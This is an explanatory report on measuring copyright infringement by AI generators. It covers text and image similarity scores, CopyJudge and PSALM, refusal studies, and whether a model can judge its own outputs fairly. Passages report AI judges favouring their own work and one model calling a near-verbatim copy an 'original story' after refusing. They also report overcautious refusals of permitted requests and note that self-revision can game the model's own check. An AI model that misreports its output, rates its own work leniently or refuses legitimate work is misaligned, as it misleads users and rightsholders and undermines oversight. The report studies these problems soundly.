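A common score called ROUGE-L is more forgiving. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then

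$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Suppose a novel about Odile, the comic-strip mouse, contains the sentence "The mouse lit the candle in her hat." A model writes "The mouse then lit a candle in her hat." Seven words match in order, and the sentences have eight and nine words. The score is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words, which is 14/17, or 0.82. If the model instead describes the same event as "Odile set fire to the wick on top of her head", only "the" and "her" match, and the score falls to 4/19, or 0.21.

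Courts do not treat similarity scores as decisive. Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims* reports that the judge in a case against the AI company Cohere declined, in an early ruling, to make any fixed percentage of copied text the test. Copying a small part of a work can infringe if that part is the "heart" of it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) designed *COPYBENCH* to measure copying that word counts miss. To test for literal copying, they gave models 200-word passages from 16 copyrighted novels and asked them to continue the text. They counted an output as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the next 50 words of the book was above 0.8.

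The test for non-literal copying used 118 novels that have published study guides. GPT-4 extracted about twenty important events from each guide's plot summary. The models then received the opening of a story based on one event and had to write an original story. A smaller model checked which of the other events appeared in it. More than five of those events counted as event copying, and more than three of the book's character names counted as character copying.

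| Type of copying | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.2% | 10.5% |
| Events | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| Characters | 4.5% | 15.6% |

(The abstract gives 5.9 percent for the larger model's event copying.) Preventing a model from repeating n-grams from copyrighted text reduced literal copying but not the other kinds. These models are now old, but the result is still evidence against filters that only match words.

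Chen and colleagues also checked their program against human annotators using the F1 score, which combines the share of real matches the program finds with the share of its reported matches that are real. The program scored 0.96 out of 1 on character names and 0.76 on events. The annotators judged only whether a name or event appeared in the story, not whether the story took too much.

The method also does not filter out unprotected elements. Event descriptions averaged about ten words, and a description that short is often closer to an unprotected idea than to protected expression. Stock events counted as much as distinctive ones. A retelling that renamed every character would score zero for character copying.

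### Measuring the distance between pictures

For pictures, the crudest score is the $L_2$ distance. A program subtracts each pixel value in one picture from the corresponding value in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root:

$$\|x-y\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2}$$

This finds exact copies. But if a generator reproduced Odile's picture shifted slightly to the left, the distance could be large, even though any viewer would see the same picture.

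Later methods compare the features that neural networks extract from pictures. LPIPS is designed to match human perception of how different two pictures look. SSCD, which comes from research on detecting copied images, was trained to recognize a picture after transformations such as cropping or recolouring, so it should recognize Odile with the colours shifted.

Neither method suits a character that a model has redrawn in a new pose, because no single earlier picture matches. Lee and colleagues point out that characters are also legally unusual. Courts normally compare one work with another, but some have compared a defendant's character with one that appears across several of the claimant's works. A program that measures the distance to a single reference picture can't make that comparison.

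*RLCP* (2024) proposes a formula meant to model the Ninth Circuit's extrinsic and intrinsic tests. It combines a perceptual score with a semantic score from CLIP, a model that represents the content of pictures as vectors. The semantic score is a poor substitute for the extrinsic test, because two pictures of a mouse beside a lighthouse should be semantically close even if they share only that idea, which copyright doesn't protect.

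### How CopyJudge imitates a court

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to put filtration into a checker for pictures. It is based on the abstraction-filtration-comparison method from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, and it compares a generated picture with a known reference work through several calls to a model that can read images, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

1. **Abstraction.** The model describes each picture in words, covering its composition, themes, colours, textures and any unusual visual elements.
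2. **Filtration.** A separate call identifies the elements that copyright probably doesn't protect, such as generic concepts, common patterns and public-domain material, and lists what remains.
3. **Comparison.** Three copies of the model each receive both pictures, the filtered lists and 18 examples of picture pairs that people had already scored. Each copy gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason.
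4. **Debate.** Each copy reads the other two's scores and reasons and may change its own score. The debate stops when the three scores are close enough together, or after five rounds.
5. **Final judgment.** Another call reads the scores, confidence levels and reasons, and produces a final score.
6. **Threshold.** The system declares infringement if the final score is above a threshold.

If CopyJudge compared Odile with the generated mouse that shares her teapot hat, its filtration step could easily remove the whiskers and the lighthouse, which are obviously standard. It would probably leave in her borrowed pose unless the model happened to recognize it from the old engraving. The debate doesn't help, because all three debaters are copies of the same model with the same information.

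### Reading CopyJudge's results

Liu and colleagues tested CopyJudge and five other methods on three sets of pictures. The first set is the 4,000 test pairs from D-Rep, an existing dataset of picture pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or 5 as infringement. They made the other two sets themselves, one from ten cartoon characters and one from ten famous artworks. The table gives accuracy on each set, then F1 on each set, all out of 100. PDF-Emb is a copy detector that its developers trained on 36,000 pairs from D-Rep.

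| Method | Accuracy, D-Rep | Accuracy, cartoons | Accuracy, artworks | F1, D-Rep | F1, cartoons | F1, artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyJudge | 75.67 | 91.67 | 93.33 | 51.04 | 90.91 | 92.86 |
| PDF-Emb | 79.90 | 61.67 | 81.67 | 57.10 | 71.60 | 80.70 |
| SSCD | 43.65 | 58.33 | 90.00 | 44.37 | 70.59 | 90.32 |
| LPIPS | 26.85 | 56.67 | 66.67 | 42.29 | 68.29 | 67.74 |
| $L_2$ distance | 27.42 | 51.67 | 50.00 | 42.32 | 67.42 | 66.67 |
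| RLCP | 27.02 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 42.23 | 66.67 | 66.67 |

Two trivial rules help in reading these numbers. If a share $p$ of the pairs infringes, a rule that flags everything has accuracy $p$ and

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The cartoon and artwork sets are each half infringing, so flagging everything as infringing scores 50.00 and 66.67, exactly what RLCP scored on both. On D-Rep, where about 27 percent of pairs count as infringing, flagging everything scores roughly 27 and 42, and RLCP, LPIPS and the $L_2$ distance all scored about the same.

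Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its highest F1, apparently on the same pictures they used to score it. If a score barely separates infringing pairs from the rest, that threshold usually flags nearly everything. The methods may not flag everything in ordinary use, where the threshold could be different. But because RLCP was scored at its best threshold, the results show that no threshold made it much better than a rule that doesn't use the pictures.

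A rule that flags nothing would be right on about 73 percent of D-Rep pairs, and CopyJudge's accuracy of 75.67 percent is less than three points higher. Its F1 is better evidence that it detects infringement, since a rule that flags nothing has an F1 of zero. But its accuracy and F1 together imply that CopyJudge caught only about 47 percent of the pairs that counted as infringing, and that about 45 percent of its flags were wrong. PDF-Emb caught about half of the infringing pairs, and a third of its flags were wrong.

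Each of the other sets has 60 images, 30 labelled infringing and 30 not. The sets are so small that the accuracy and F1 figures together give the exact number of images classified correctly in each group.

| Method | Cartoons caught | Cartoons wrongly flagged | Artworks caught | Artworks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| PDF-Emb | 29 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
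| CopyJudge | 25 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The cartoon result is the best evidence for CopyJudge. The other detectors could catch the copied characters only by also flagging most of the harmless pictures, while CopyJudge wrongly flagged none. Because the test used 60 images, CopyJudge's true accuracy on pictures like these could plausibly be from 82 to 96 percent, still far above that of its rivals.

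On artworks, CopyJudge leads SSCD by two images. SSCD caught more copies, so a developer who cared mostly about missed copies might prefer it. SSCD also just compares vectors, while CopyJudge took 88.7 seconds per pair, mostly for the debate. At that speed, a service that made ten million pictures a day would need more than 10,000 instances of CopyJudge running around the clock to compare each picture with one reference work.

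### What the labels measure

None of the labels came from a court or, as far as Liu and colleagues report, from a lawyer. The people who rated D-Rep pairs judged similarity, which includes everything that filtration is supposed to remove. They could reasonably give a 4 to two pictures of a mouse in oilskins beside a lighthouse. A checker that applied the law correctly would clear that pair and be marked wrong, so perfect filtration could lower its score on D-Rep.

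For the cartoon and artwork sets, Liu and colleagues hand-picked one infringing and one non-infringing image of each subject from each of three generators. Anyone doing this would probably pick clear examples, so we can learn little from the results about doubtful cases, where people disagree and a checker would be most useful.

A more basic problem with the artwork labels is that at least eight of the ten works, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night*, are long out of copyright, so copying them is not infringement. Each work supplied three of the 30 images labelled infringing, so at most six of those images came from the other two works. CopyJudge flagged 26 of the 30, so at least 20 of the answers scored as correct were legally wrong.

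Famous paintings are convenient for testing whether a program can recognize a resemblance, but those in the public domain are less suitable for testing judgments about infringement. CopyJudge's filtration prompt instructs the model to remove public-domain elements, and GPT-4o can certainly identify the *Mona Lisa* as a public-domain work. In one published example, CopyJudge gave a picture a score of 0.9 and cited "the iconic nature of the original artwork" as a reason to suspect infringement, although a work's fame is not a reason to find infringement under copyright law.

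### What filtration and debate added

Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of CopyJudge helped, using 200 random pairs from D-Rep and running each version five times.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 73.7 | 42.4 |
| With debate | 75.0 | 43.5 |
| With abstraction and filtration | 76.5 | 44.8 |
| With human-scored examples | 76.5 | 48.4 |
| With filtration and debate | 77.5 | 47.6 |
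| With all three | 78.5 | 51.7 |

Each part seems to help a little. The full system got about ten more pairs right out of 200 than GPT-4o alone. Adding only filtration gained five or six pairs, and repeated runs of that version varied by about three pairs either way.

The human-scored examples raised F1 more than either of the other parts, which makes sense because the labels were human ratings and the examples show the model how people rate. This gives less support to the idea that the legal steps produce most of the improvement. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the filtration step removed the right elements, so the small gain might come from describing the pictures carefully before scoring them.

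CopyJudge's published failures suggest that filtration doesn't always affect the score. It gave 4.0 out of 5 to two pictures of colourful streets that people had rated 1. Its stated reason was that the pictures probably showed a common cultural scene, which made infringement less likely. The model had identified the unprotected element but counted it anyway. Because the clothes, pose and style differed, it gave 2.0 to two pictures of the same person that people had rated 5. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to oversensitivity to composition and trouble recognizing real people.

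Liu and colleagues also used the score to change what a generator produced, by having a model rewrite a prompt until CopyJudge's score for the resulting picture fell far enough. For prompts that named a cartoon character, this lowered the average score on Stable Diffusion from 0.81 to 0.45. However, CopyJudge was used both to guide the rewriting and to score the final pictures, and Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of those pictures. The result shows that rewriting the prompts lowered CopyJudge's scores, but it doesn't establish that the characters were removed.

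### Finding a small copied part

A similarity score for a whole picture can miss a copied detail. Suppose Odile's teapot fills 5 percent of a generated picture and matches the original at 0.95, while the rest matches at 0.30. The average, weighted by area, is about 0.33, which is low enough to suggest that nothing was copied.

*AMCR* addresses this by comparing regions. As a diffusion model turns noise into a picture, it computes how strongly each patch relates to each word of the prompt. AMCR uses these links to choose which patches to emphasize, then compares them with every patch of the reference work. Its formula gives the most weight to the closest match, so the teapot would count for much more than 5 percent. However, the teapot might get little emphasis if the prompt never mentioned a hat.

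The reported results are hard to use. On D-Rep, AMCR reached an accuracy of 0.735 and an F1 of 0.574, compared with 0.431 and 0.501 for SSCD, but flagging nothing would be about as accurate as AMCR. The other test used pictures from LAION-5B, and the paper doesn't explain who decided which of them infringed. Some of the numbers are also impossible. The paper reports an accuracy of 0.307 and an F1 of 0.573 for $L_2$ distance, but a method with that accuracy can't have an F1 above 0.47 at the same threshold. The LPIPS figures have the same problem.

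### PSALM and written works

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* describes PSALM, a system for judging texts under EU law. Unlike CopyJudge, PSALM scores possible defences as well as resemblance. Six of its ten evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scene sequence and world-building. The other four measure how strongly an output resembles a parody, a pastiche or a quotation, and how much of the two texts consists of stock elements.

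Each evaluator is a small graph of questions. To compare characters, for example, GPT-5-nano answers six:

- whether the characters share distinctive traits and mannerisms;
- whether they change in the same way over the story;
- whether their relationships follow the same pattern;
- whether they have the same background and motives;
- whether they behave and express emotion alike;
- whether they play the same role, such as mentor or villain.

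The model answers each question with one of five grades, from clearly different to nearly identical. A final prompt gives the model all six answers and the weight for each. Traits, development and relationships get the most weight, and role gets the least, because anyone may use a role such as villain. The model then chooses an overall verdict, which the program converts to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

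The weights do part of the filtration, and anyone can inspect and change them, but they reflect only the developers' reading of the law. Scharrenberg and Sun, who built PSALM, did not adjust them to match decisions by courts or experts. They also accept that legal reasoning isn't always additive. Under EU law, a parody must evoke an earlier work and differ noticeably from it. A very funny text that hardly differs from its source would fail that test, yet PSALM could still give it a respectable parody score.

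To validate PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun wrote 50 pairs of texts, one for each of the five levels of each evaluator, and ran each pair five times. About 95 percent of the scores were within 0.1 of the intended score, and the average error was 0.037. The largest errors were on character similarity and pastiche. Scharrenberg and Sun claim only that this shows stable measurement, not that a lawyer or court would agree with the scores. They trust PSALM more to recognize very high or very low similarity than to settle borderline cases.

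If the same person writes the instructions and the examples, a high score shows that the model followed the instructions, but not whether the instructions describe the law correctly.

### What PSALM found when a model copied

Scharrenberg and Sun then used PSALM to study copying. They took a small Llama model and trained it further on about 500 passages from pre-1900 Dutch literature, translated into modern Dutch and English. They are open about using these out-of-copyright works as substitutes for protected ones. They paired each passage with a prompt asking for the scene it contained. They then used a technique called unlearning to train the model not to reproduce about 130 of the passages.

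For those passages in English, the average scores before and after the further training were:

| Type of score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Style and narrative voice | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Character, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Defences and stock elements | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The word overlap was 1.00, so the outputs were almost word-for-word copies. A copy has the same style and plot as the original, so this isn't strong evidence that the model had adopted the authors' style. A simple text match would have caught the copying.

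PSALM's score for the quotation defence rose from near zero to between a third and a half of the maximum as the model copied more text, because PSALM scored the copied passages as partly like quotations. In this case, more copying made the model's defence look stronger. The EU quotation exception also requires a legitimate purpose and, where possible, credit to the author. PSALM includes questions about both, but the other answers evidently outweighed them. The score for the stock elements defence stayed in the middle of the scale throughout, even though the trained model was reproducing whole passages.

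Unlearning gives a better test of whether PSALM detects more than copied words. After unlearning, exact matches on the chosen works fell to zero and the other word-overlap scores fell to between 0.15 and 0.20, while style and narrative voice scored between 0.25 and 0.35. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that some of the original writers' style survived. In English, the original model already scored 0.18 without any special training on these works, so the difference is small. The Dutch results support their conclusion better. The original model scored 0.08 for style and voice and 0.04 for the story elements, and the story scores after unlearning were between 0.15 and 0.35.

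They also report that the unlearned models were not statistically equivalent to the original one. The table they cite doesn't support that claim, because it compares the unlearned models with the fully trained models, on works the unlearned models were not supposed to forget. Failing to prove that two models are equivalent also wouldn't prove that they differ.

PSALM compares short passages with earlier passages that the experimenters supply. Detecting a plot copied across a whole novel would need a different method, as would searching for an unknown source. Nobody has yet tested whether a user could word a text so that PSALM scores it wrongly.

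### Stronger models and the missing test

CopyJudge used GPT-4o and PSALM used a deliberately small model, and both models are well behind the best of late 2026. A stronger model would probably recognize faces better and give fewer contradictory answers. But no published study appears to have compared any model's judgments of substantial similarity with lawyers' labels, or a 2026 model's judgments with court decisions. The closest evidence comes from other fields.

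*Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as human judges who had already decided them. The model applied precedent competently. The study used an experiment partly because published cases make a poor test. Settlements introduce bias, opinions usually leave out the factual record, and the outcome may be in the model's training data. The last problem is serious for copyright, because any recent model's training data will include text about the "Stairway to Heaven" and Miles Davis tattoo cases.

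*InsightPro* (2026) had three experts score 72 research ideas on six qualities. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts, down to 0.43 for a small open model. If stronger models also agree better with people about copyright, current models would do better than CopyJudge's results suggest. That pattern might not hold, because judging copyright similarity, unlike scoring an idea, can depend on facts such as who drew a pose first.

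*BenGER* (2026) used AI models to grade answers to problems in German law. On average, the AI grader came within 0.01 points of the human reviewers. On human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini passed a formal test for replacing a human reviewer, with a score of 0.60, but on AI-written answers it scored zero. Its correlation with humans on whether the result was correct also fell, from 0.76 to 0.62. The finding is tentative because there were only five reviewers, but if it holds, validating a generator's checker only on human works could be misleading.

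Courts may soon have to decide how much validation is enough. Authors are suing the language model developers Databricks and Mosaic over the use of their books. Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (2026) reports that the defendants argued in July that a proposed witness was not an expert because he had asked ChatGPT whether a model memorized works and repeated its answers. Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that authors replied in August, apparently in the same case, that using a language model for testing was no reason to exclude an expert's opinion that a model memorizes authors' styles and works. The judge has moved the hearing to December 18, according to *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits.

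In a copyright dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross Intelligence, Judge Bibas (2023) summarized the general rule that an expert must be qualified, use a reliable method and give evidence that fits the case. Courts have not rejected AI assistance as such. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes one court that refused to exclude an expert who had used a language model to double-check his work, and another that wanted a hearing on reliability before admitting AI-generated evidence. An expert relying on CopyJudge could say how often it agrees with people who rate pictures, but not how often it agrees with copyright lawyers.

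### What would show legal validity

Having 15 lawyers label 300 pairs, as the previous section proposed, would supply the missing labels. A checker's developer should set the threshold using some of the pairs and report results only on the rest. The developer should also report scores for SSCD, for flagging everything and for flagging nothing, so that readers can see what the legal steps add. Separate results for near copies, redrawn characters and generic resemblances would be more useful than one accuracy figure, because a checker could be accurate enough to block near copies but perform badly on the other two. Even if it made no mistakes on 100 near copies, its true error rate on such pairs could still be about 3 percent.

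Agreement with lawyers would not prove that a checker reaches its answers for legally sound reasons. Running the checker on edited versions of the pictures would test this, and would need little work from experts because the right answers are mostly uncontroversial.

| Change | How a valid checker should respond |
|---|---|
| Remove the teapot and red stitches from the generated mouse | Clear it |
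| Remove the lighthouse, coat and lantern instead | Still flag it |
| Replace Odile with a painting from 1665 and copy that closely | Clear it |
| Supply evidence that the teapot hat appeared in an 1850s engraving | Give the teapot no weight |

CopyJudge would probably fail the painting test, given its results on artworks. An ordinary similarity score would also fail it, and would probably fail the first two edits. Passing all four would show that a checker can filter when it has the facts. The developer would then have to test the checker with and without an information sheet on each work to find out how often it has them.

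Some of the pairs should be unpublished works so that a model can't rely on remembered answers. Researchers could also record a checker's verdicts on the pictures in pending lawsuits before any court rules. There are too few such cases to estimate accuracy, but confident errors on several of them would be a reason to doubt the checker.

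## Whether a model can judge its own work fairly

PSALM used an OpenAI model to judge text from a Meta model. A system that checked its own drafts would lack that separation, and using a second model from the same company would add only a little. Every checker makes mistakes, so fairness depends on whether a judge makes more of them on its own work. If a judge approved 10 percent of the infringing pictures made by other companies' generators and 15 percent of its own, the extra 5 percentage points would be the result of letting it check itself, unless its own pictures were harder to judge.

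### Knowing where a text came from

A model can reproduce a paragraph from a novel without any record of the title or author, though the newest models can often identify the author afterwards. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 percent of stories by authors it had rated very familiar, 20 percent of those by moderately familiar authors, and none of 91 stories by unknown ones. Asking a model for the source of its own draft might therefore work if the draft copies a bestselling novelist, but probably not if it copies an artist as obscure as Odile's.

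Naming an author also doesn't identify a specific work to compare the output against. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer behind 78 percent of the Nature journals' peer reviews that came out after its training data ended. It can't have memorized those reviews, so it must have relied on style and subject matter. A judge that named an author in this way might only have detected an imitation of that author's style. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) found that Llama 3 could name the author of a third of its excerpts and treated this as a sign of memorization, assuming that the model had no profile of each author's style. That assumption no longer holds for the strongest models.

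A model may keep some trace of whether an answer came from its prompt or its memory. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a short document and a question, such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed its report. But when the researchers swapped in the internal state from another run, built up while answering, the report always matched that other run. The reports evidently relied on information left over from the process of answering.

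This result covers one-fact questions and models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the researchers kept only runs whose original reports were correct. They don't claim that such reports are reliable in general. Even a reliable report that the text came from memory would not identify the book. The developer's records can show that a text was in the training data, but, as *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out, this doesn't show that the model recalled it. The user may have pasted the same chapter into the prompt.

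### Recognizing copyrighted material in the prompt

Two studies gave the model the copyrighted text, so it did not have to find the source itself. In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) sent 43,200 queries to six language models, asking them to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate passages from books, news articles, film scripts and software documentation. GPT-4 Turbo refused 53 percent of requests to repeat a passage, 19 percent of requests to translate one and no requests to paraphrase one. Changing the copyright notice on a passage made almost no difference to how the other five models behaved.

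In one response in that study, a model misdescribed its own output. It declined to repeat a passage because of copyright and offered what it called an original story instead. The story's word-overlap score against the passage was above 0.8, which means it used most of the same words. The researchers still counted the response as a false alarm because the model had not done what the user asked.

*Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of 12 models that read images, using 50,000 pairs, each a request with a picture of a text. The table shows the share of requests that each of four models refused. The last column is the average across all four tasks when the prompt included the work's copyright notice as text.

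| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate | Average, no notice | Average, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 53% | 8% | 95% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 22% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 | 22% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The eight open-weight models averaged between 3 and 7 percent without a notice. All 12 models are now old, but the pattern across tasks is still informative. The models most often refused to repeat text, which is copying that a simple text match would catch. They hardly ever refused to paraphrase, where someone has to judge how much protected expression remains.

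But refusing is not always right. A novelist who uploads her own chapter and asks for a translation is doing nothing wrong, yet both studies would count the translation as a potential violation. A missing copyright notice doesn't show whether a work is protected, since copyright doesn't depend on one. These experiments therefore measured caution about certain kinds of request, not whether a model can judge substantial similarity.

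The 2025 work also tested CopyGuard, a tool that supplies the missing information. It reads any notice in the picture. If there is none, it searches the web for the source and checks whether copyright still applies. It then warns the model if the request looks risky. With CopyGuard, Gemini 2.0's average refusal rate rose from 1 to 62 percent. CopyGuard refused none of 80 requests involving uncopyrighted material, though with so few requests the true refusal rate could be nearly 4 percent.

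### Favouring its own writing

A model that can recognize its own writing may judge it leniently. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own news summaries from those written by people and two other models 73.5 percent of the time. Further training on 500 examples raised two weaker models' accuracy above 90 percent, and the better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

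For a while, models seemed worse than that at recognizing their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 texts of about 500 words, 100 by each model, and asked each model whether it had written each text. The models averaged 72 percent accuracy, while always answering "no" would have been right 90 percent of the time. When asked to pick the author from a list, they chose a GPT or Claude model 97.7 percent of the time.

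That result is already out of date. In December 2026, Desai and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98 percent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies tested, no more than 35 percent of the answers were right. A model from one of the three largest developers, when used as a judge, can now usually tell when a text came from its own company.

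Models that recognise their own answers don't always favour them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between answers that two other AI judges had scored as equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43 percent for comparable answers by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19 percent, against a baseline of 42 percent.

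Much of a model's apparent favouritism toward its own answers may be confusion, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognize a wrong answer from any source. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges still chose wrong answers nearly as often, and this uncertainty accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference measured in earlier studies.

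The closest parallel to a copyright check is a yes-or-no verdict on whether an output meets a rule. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, collected such verdicts from 12 judges on tasks where a program could check the right answer. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed failures of its own and failures by unrelated models:

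$$R = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge with no self-preference has $R = 1$. On instruction-following tasks, 11 of the 12 judges scored above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On programming tasks, GPT-5 scored about 20. It was also the most accurate judge on those tasks, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so its few mistakes disproportionately involved its own code. This could happen without favoritism, because the bugs that remain in a strong programmer's code are the ones it can't see while writing or checking it.

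A model can also rate a draft more favorably when the developer presents it as the model's own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list, so prose style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. But labeling a selection as the judge's own rather than another language model's raised its score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it.

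Conversation structure can have the same effect without any label. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated the same output as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In a coding test, the chance that the judge scored a working patch above a broken one fell from 99 percent in a new conversation to 92 percent in the original one.

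None of these experiments concerned copyright. A model that overrates its own prose might not underrate how much that prose resembles someone else's. But calling a draft original enough is a favourable verdict, so a model biased towards favourable verdicts on its own work would miss copies.

### Blind spots in common

Using a sibling model as the judge does not fully solve the problem. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some also favoured captions by related models, which they attribute to shared components and overlapping training data. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unusually high score to its own caption, which included an invented detail,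 presumably because it made the same error about the image both times.

For example, if a generator has learned Odile's teapot from thousands of unlicensed drawings, a judge model trained on the same drawings may mistake the teapot for a stock cartoon element.

Some arithmetic shows what this costs. If two judges each miss a share $m$ of copies, and their mistakes have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

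$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If each judge misses $m = 10$ percent of copies and their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of copies get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent do, so the second judge catches less than half of the copies the first one misses. If their mistakes are identical, it catches none of them. CopyJudge uses a panel of identical models, whose mistakes are probably close to identical.

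### What the developer gains

The developer writes the judging model's instructions, sets its threshold and chooses the examples that test it. The developer earns money from pictures that users like, and many users like pictures of famous characters. It also wants to look careful in court.

These interests need not cancel out. A developer that followed its own interests would be strict about the studio's characters and lenient about Odile. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, a studio with 200 registered characters could threaten a developer with $30 million in damages, and *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that actual damages can be much higher. An artist who never registered her strip can't claim statutory damages.

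A model's judgement of its own outputs could become biased without anyone intending it. Suppose staff adjust the threshold for blocking outputs in response to complaints. Users complain immediately when the system blocks their pictures, while the artists it copies rarely complain. Each adjustment would then make the judge a little more lenient towards outputs that resemble obscure work. No published study appears to have measured whether this happens.

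### What self-checking does better

The generating model has the whole conversation, which may show that the user asked for a parody or uploaded her own drawings. The internal trace that Afendulev and colleagues found exists only in the run that produced the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence that models can compare a text with internal activations from before they produced it. A self-check might use such signals, which are unavailable to a judge that receives only the finished text, to flag a passage that the model had recited.

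But Khullar and colleagues found that judges were most lenient in the same conversation that produced the draft. As a compromise, a developer could pass the draft and the user's request to a new conversation without saying who wrote the draft. That would keep the evidence of a parody but lose the internal trace.

A self-checking model can also revise its output. If its check finds that the teapot resembles Odile's, it can draw a different hat, and the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. This helps a user who only wanted a cheerful mouse, but not a parodist who needs the teapot. Repeated revision also carries a risk, because a generator that keeps trying until its output passes its own check may produce a resemblance the check misses instead of removing it.

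AI judges cost much less than people. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two AI judges score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human judges would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. The cheaper AI judge cost about 0.7 cents per answer. But the filter in the earlier illustration saved only 0.4 cents per output, so running even that judge on every output would cost more than it saved. A self-check in the same conversation should cost less, since the model has already processed the request and the draft.

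### Making the check more independent

A developer could give the judgment to a separate monitor model, search an index of its training data, or let an outside auditor examine the system.

| Difficulty | Monitor from another company | Search of the training data | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown source | Remains, unless the monitor can search | Solved for close copies | Reduced, if the auditor can see the data |
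| Favouring its own work | Mostly solved | Solved | Solved |
| Shared blind spots | Reduced | Solved for close copies | Reduced, if people do the judging |
| Developer's interests | Remain | Remain | Reduced |

The evidence is strongest for using separate monitors. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a majority vote of five models from different families, self-preference fell, though not to zero, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Including good judges mattered more than mixing families, so independence alone isn't a good reason to replace a strong judge with a weak one. Changing the instructions is less dependable. Yang and colleagues cut the bias by 31.5 percent on average by having judges compare answers on five criteria separately, but Pombal and colleagues saw slightly more self-preference when judges considered one criterion at a time.

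Searching the training data doesn't favour any model's output, and it is the only one of the three that directly supplies a reference work. Programs already exist that find exact word sequences in huge text collections. However, Desai and colleagues note that outsiders can't run them on the leading companies' training data, so a rightsholder would have to take the developer's word for the result. As with any matching program, someone must also decide whether a match matters.

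Only an auditor addresses the developer's conflict of interest, and only if the developer can't dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome report. A random sample of outputs would be of little use to the auditor, because if one output in 100,000 infringes, a sample of 10,000 will most likely contain none. The auditor would do better to submit known copies, including copies of obscure works, and compare how often the judge misses copies of studios' work and of unknown artists' work. The auditor should also examine the drafts that scored just below the threshold, and the record of who changed the threshold and why.

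### Testing one judge on everyone's outputs

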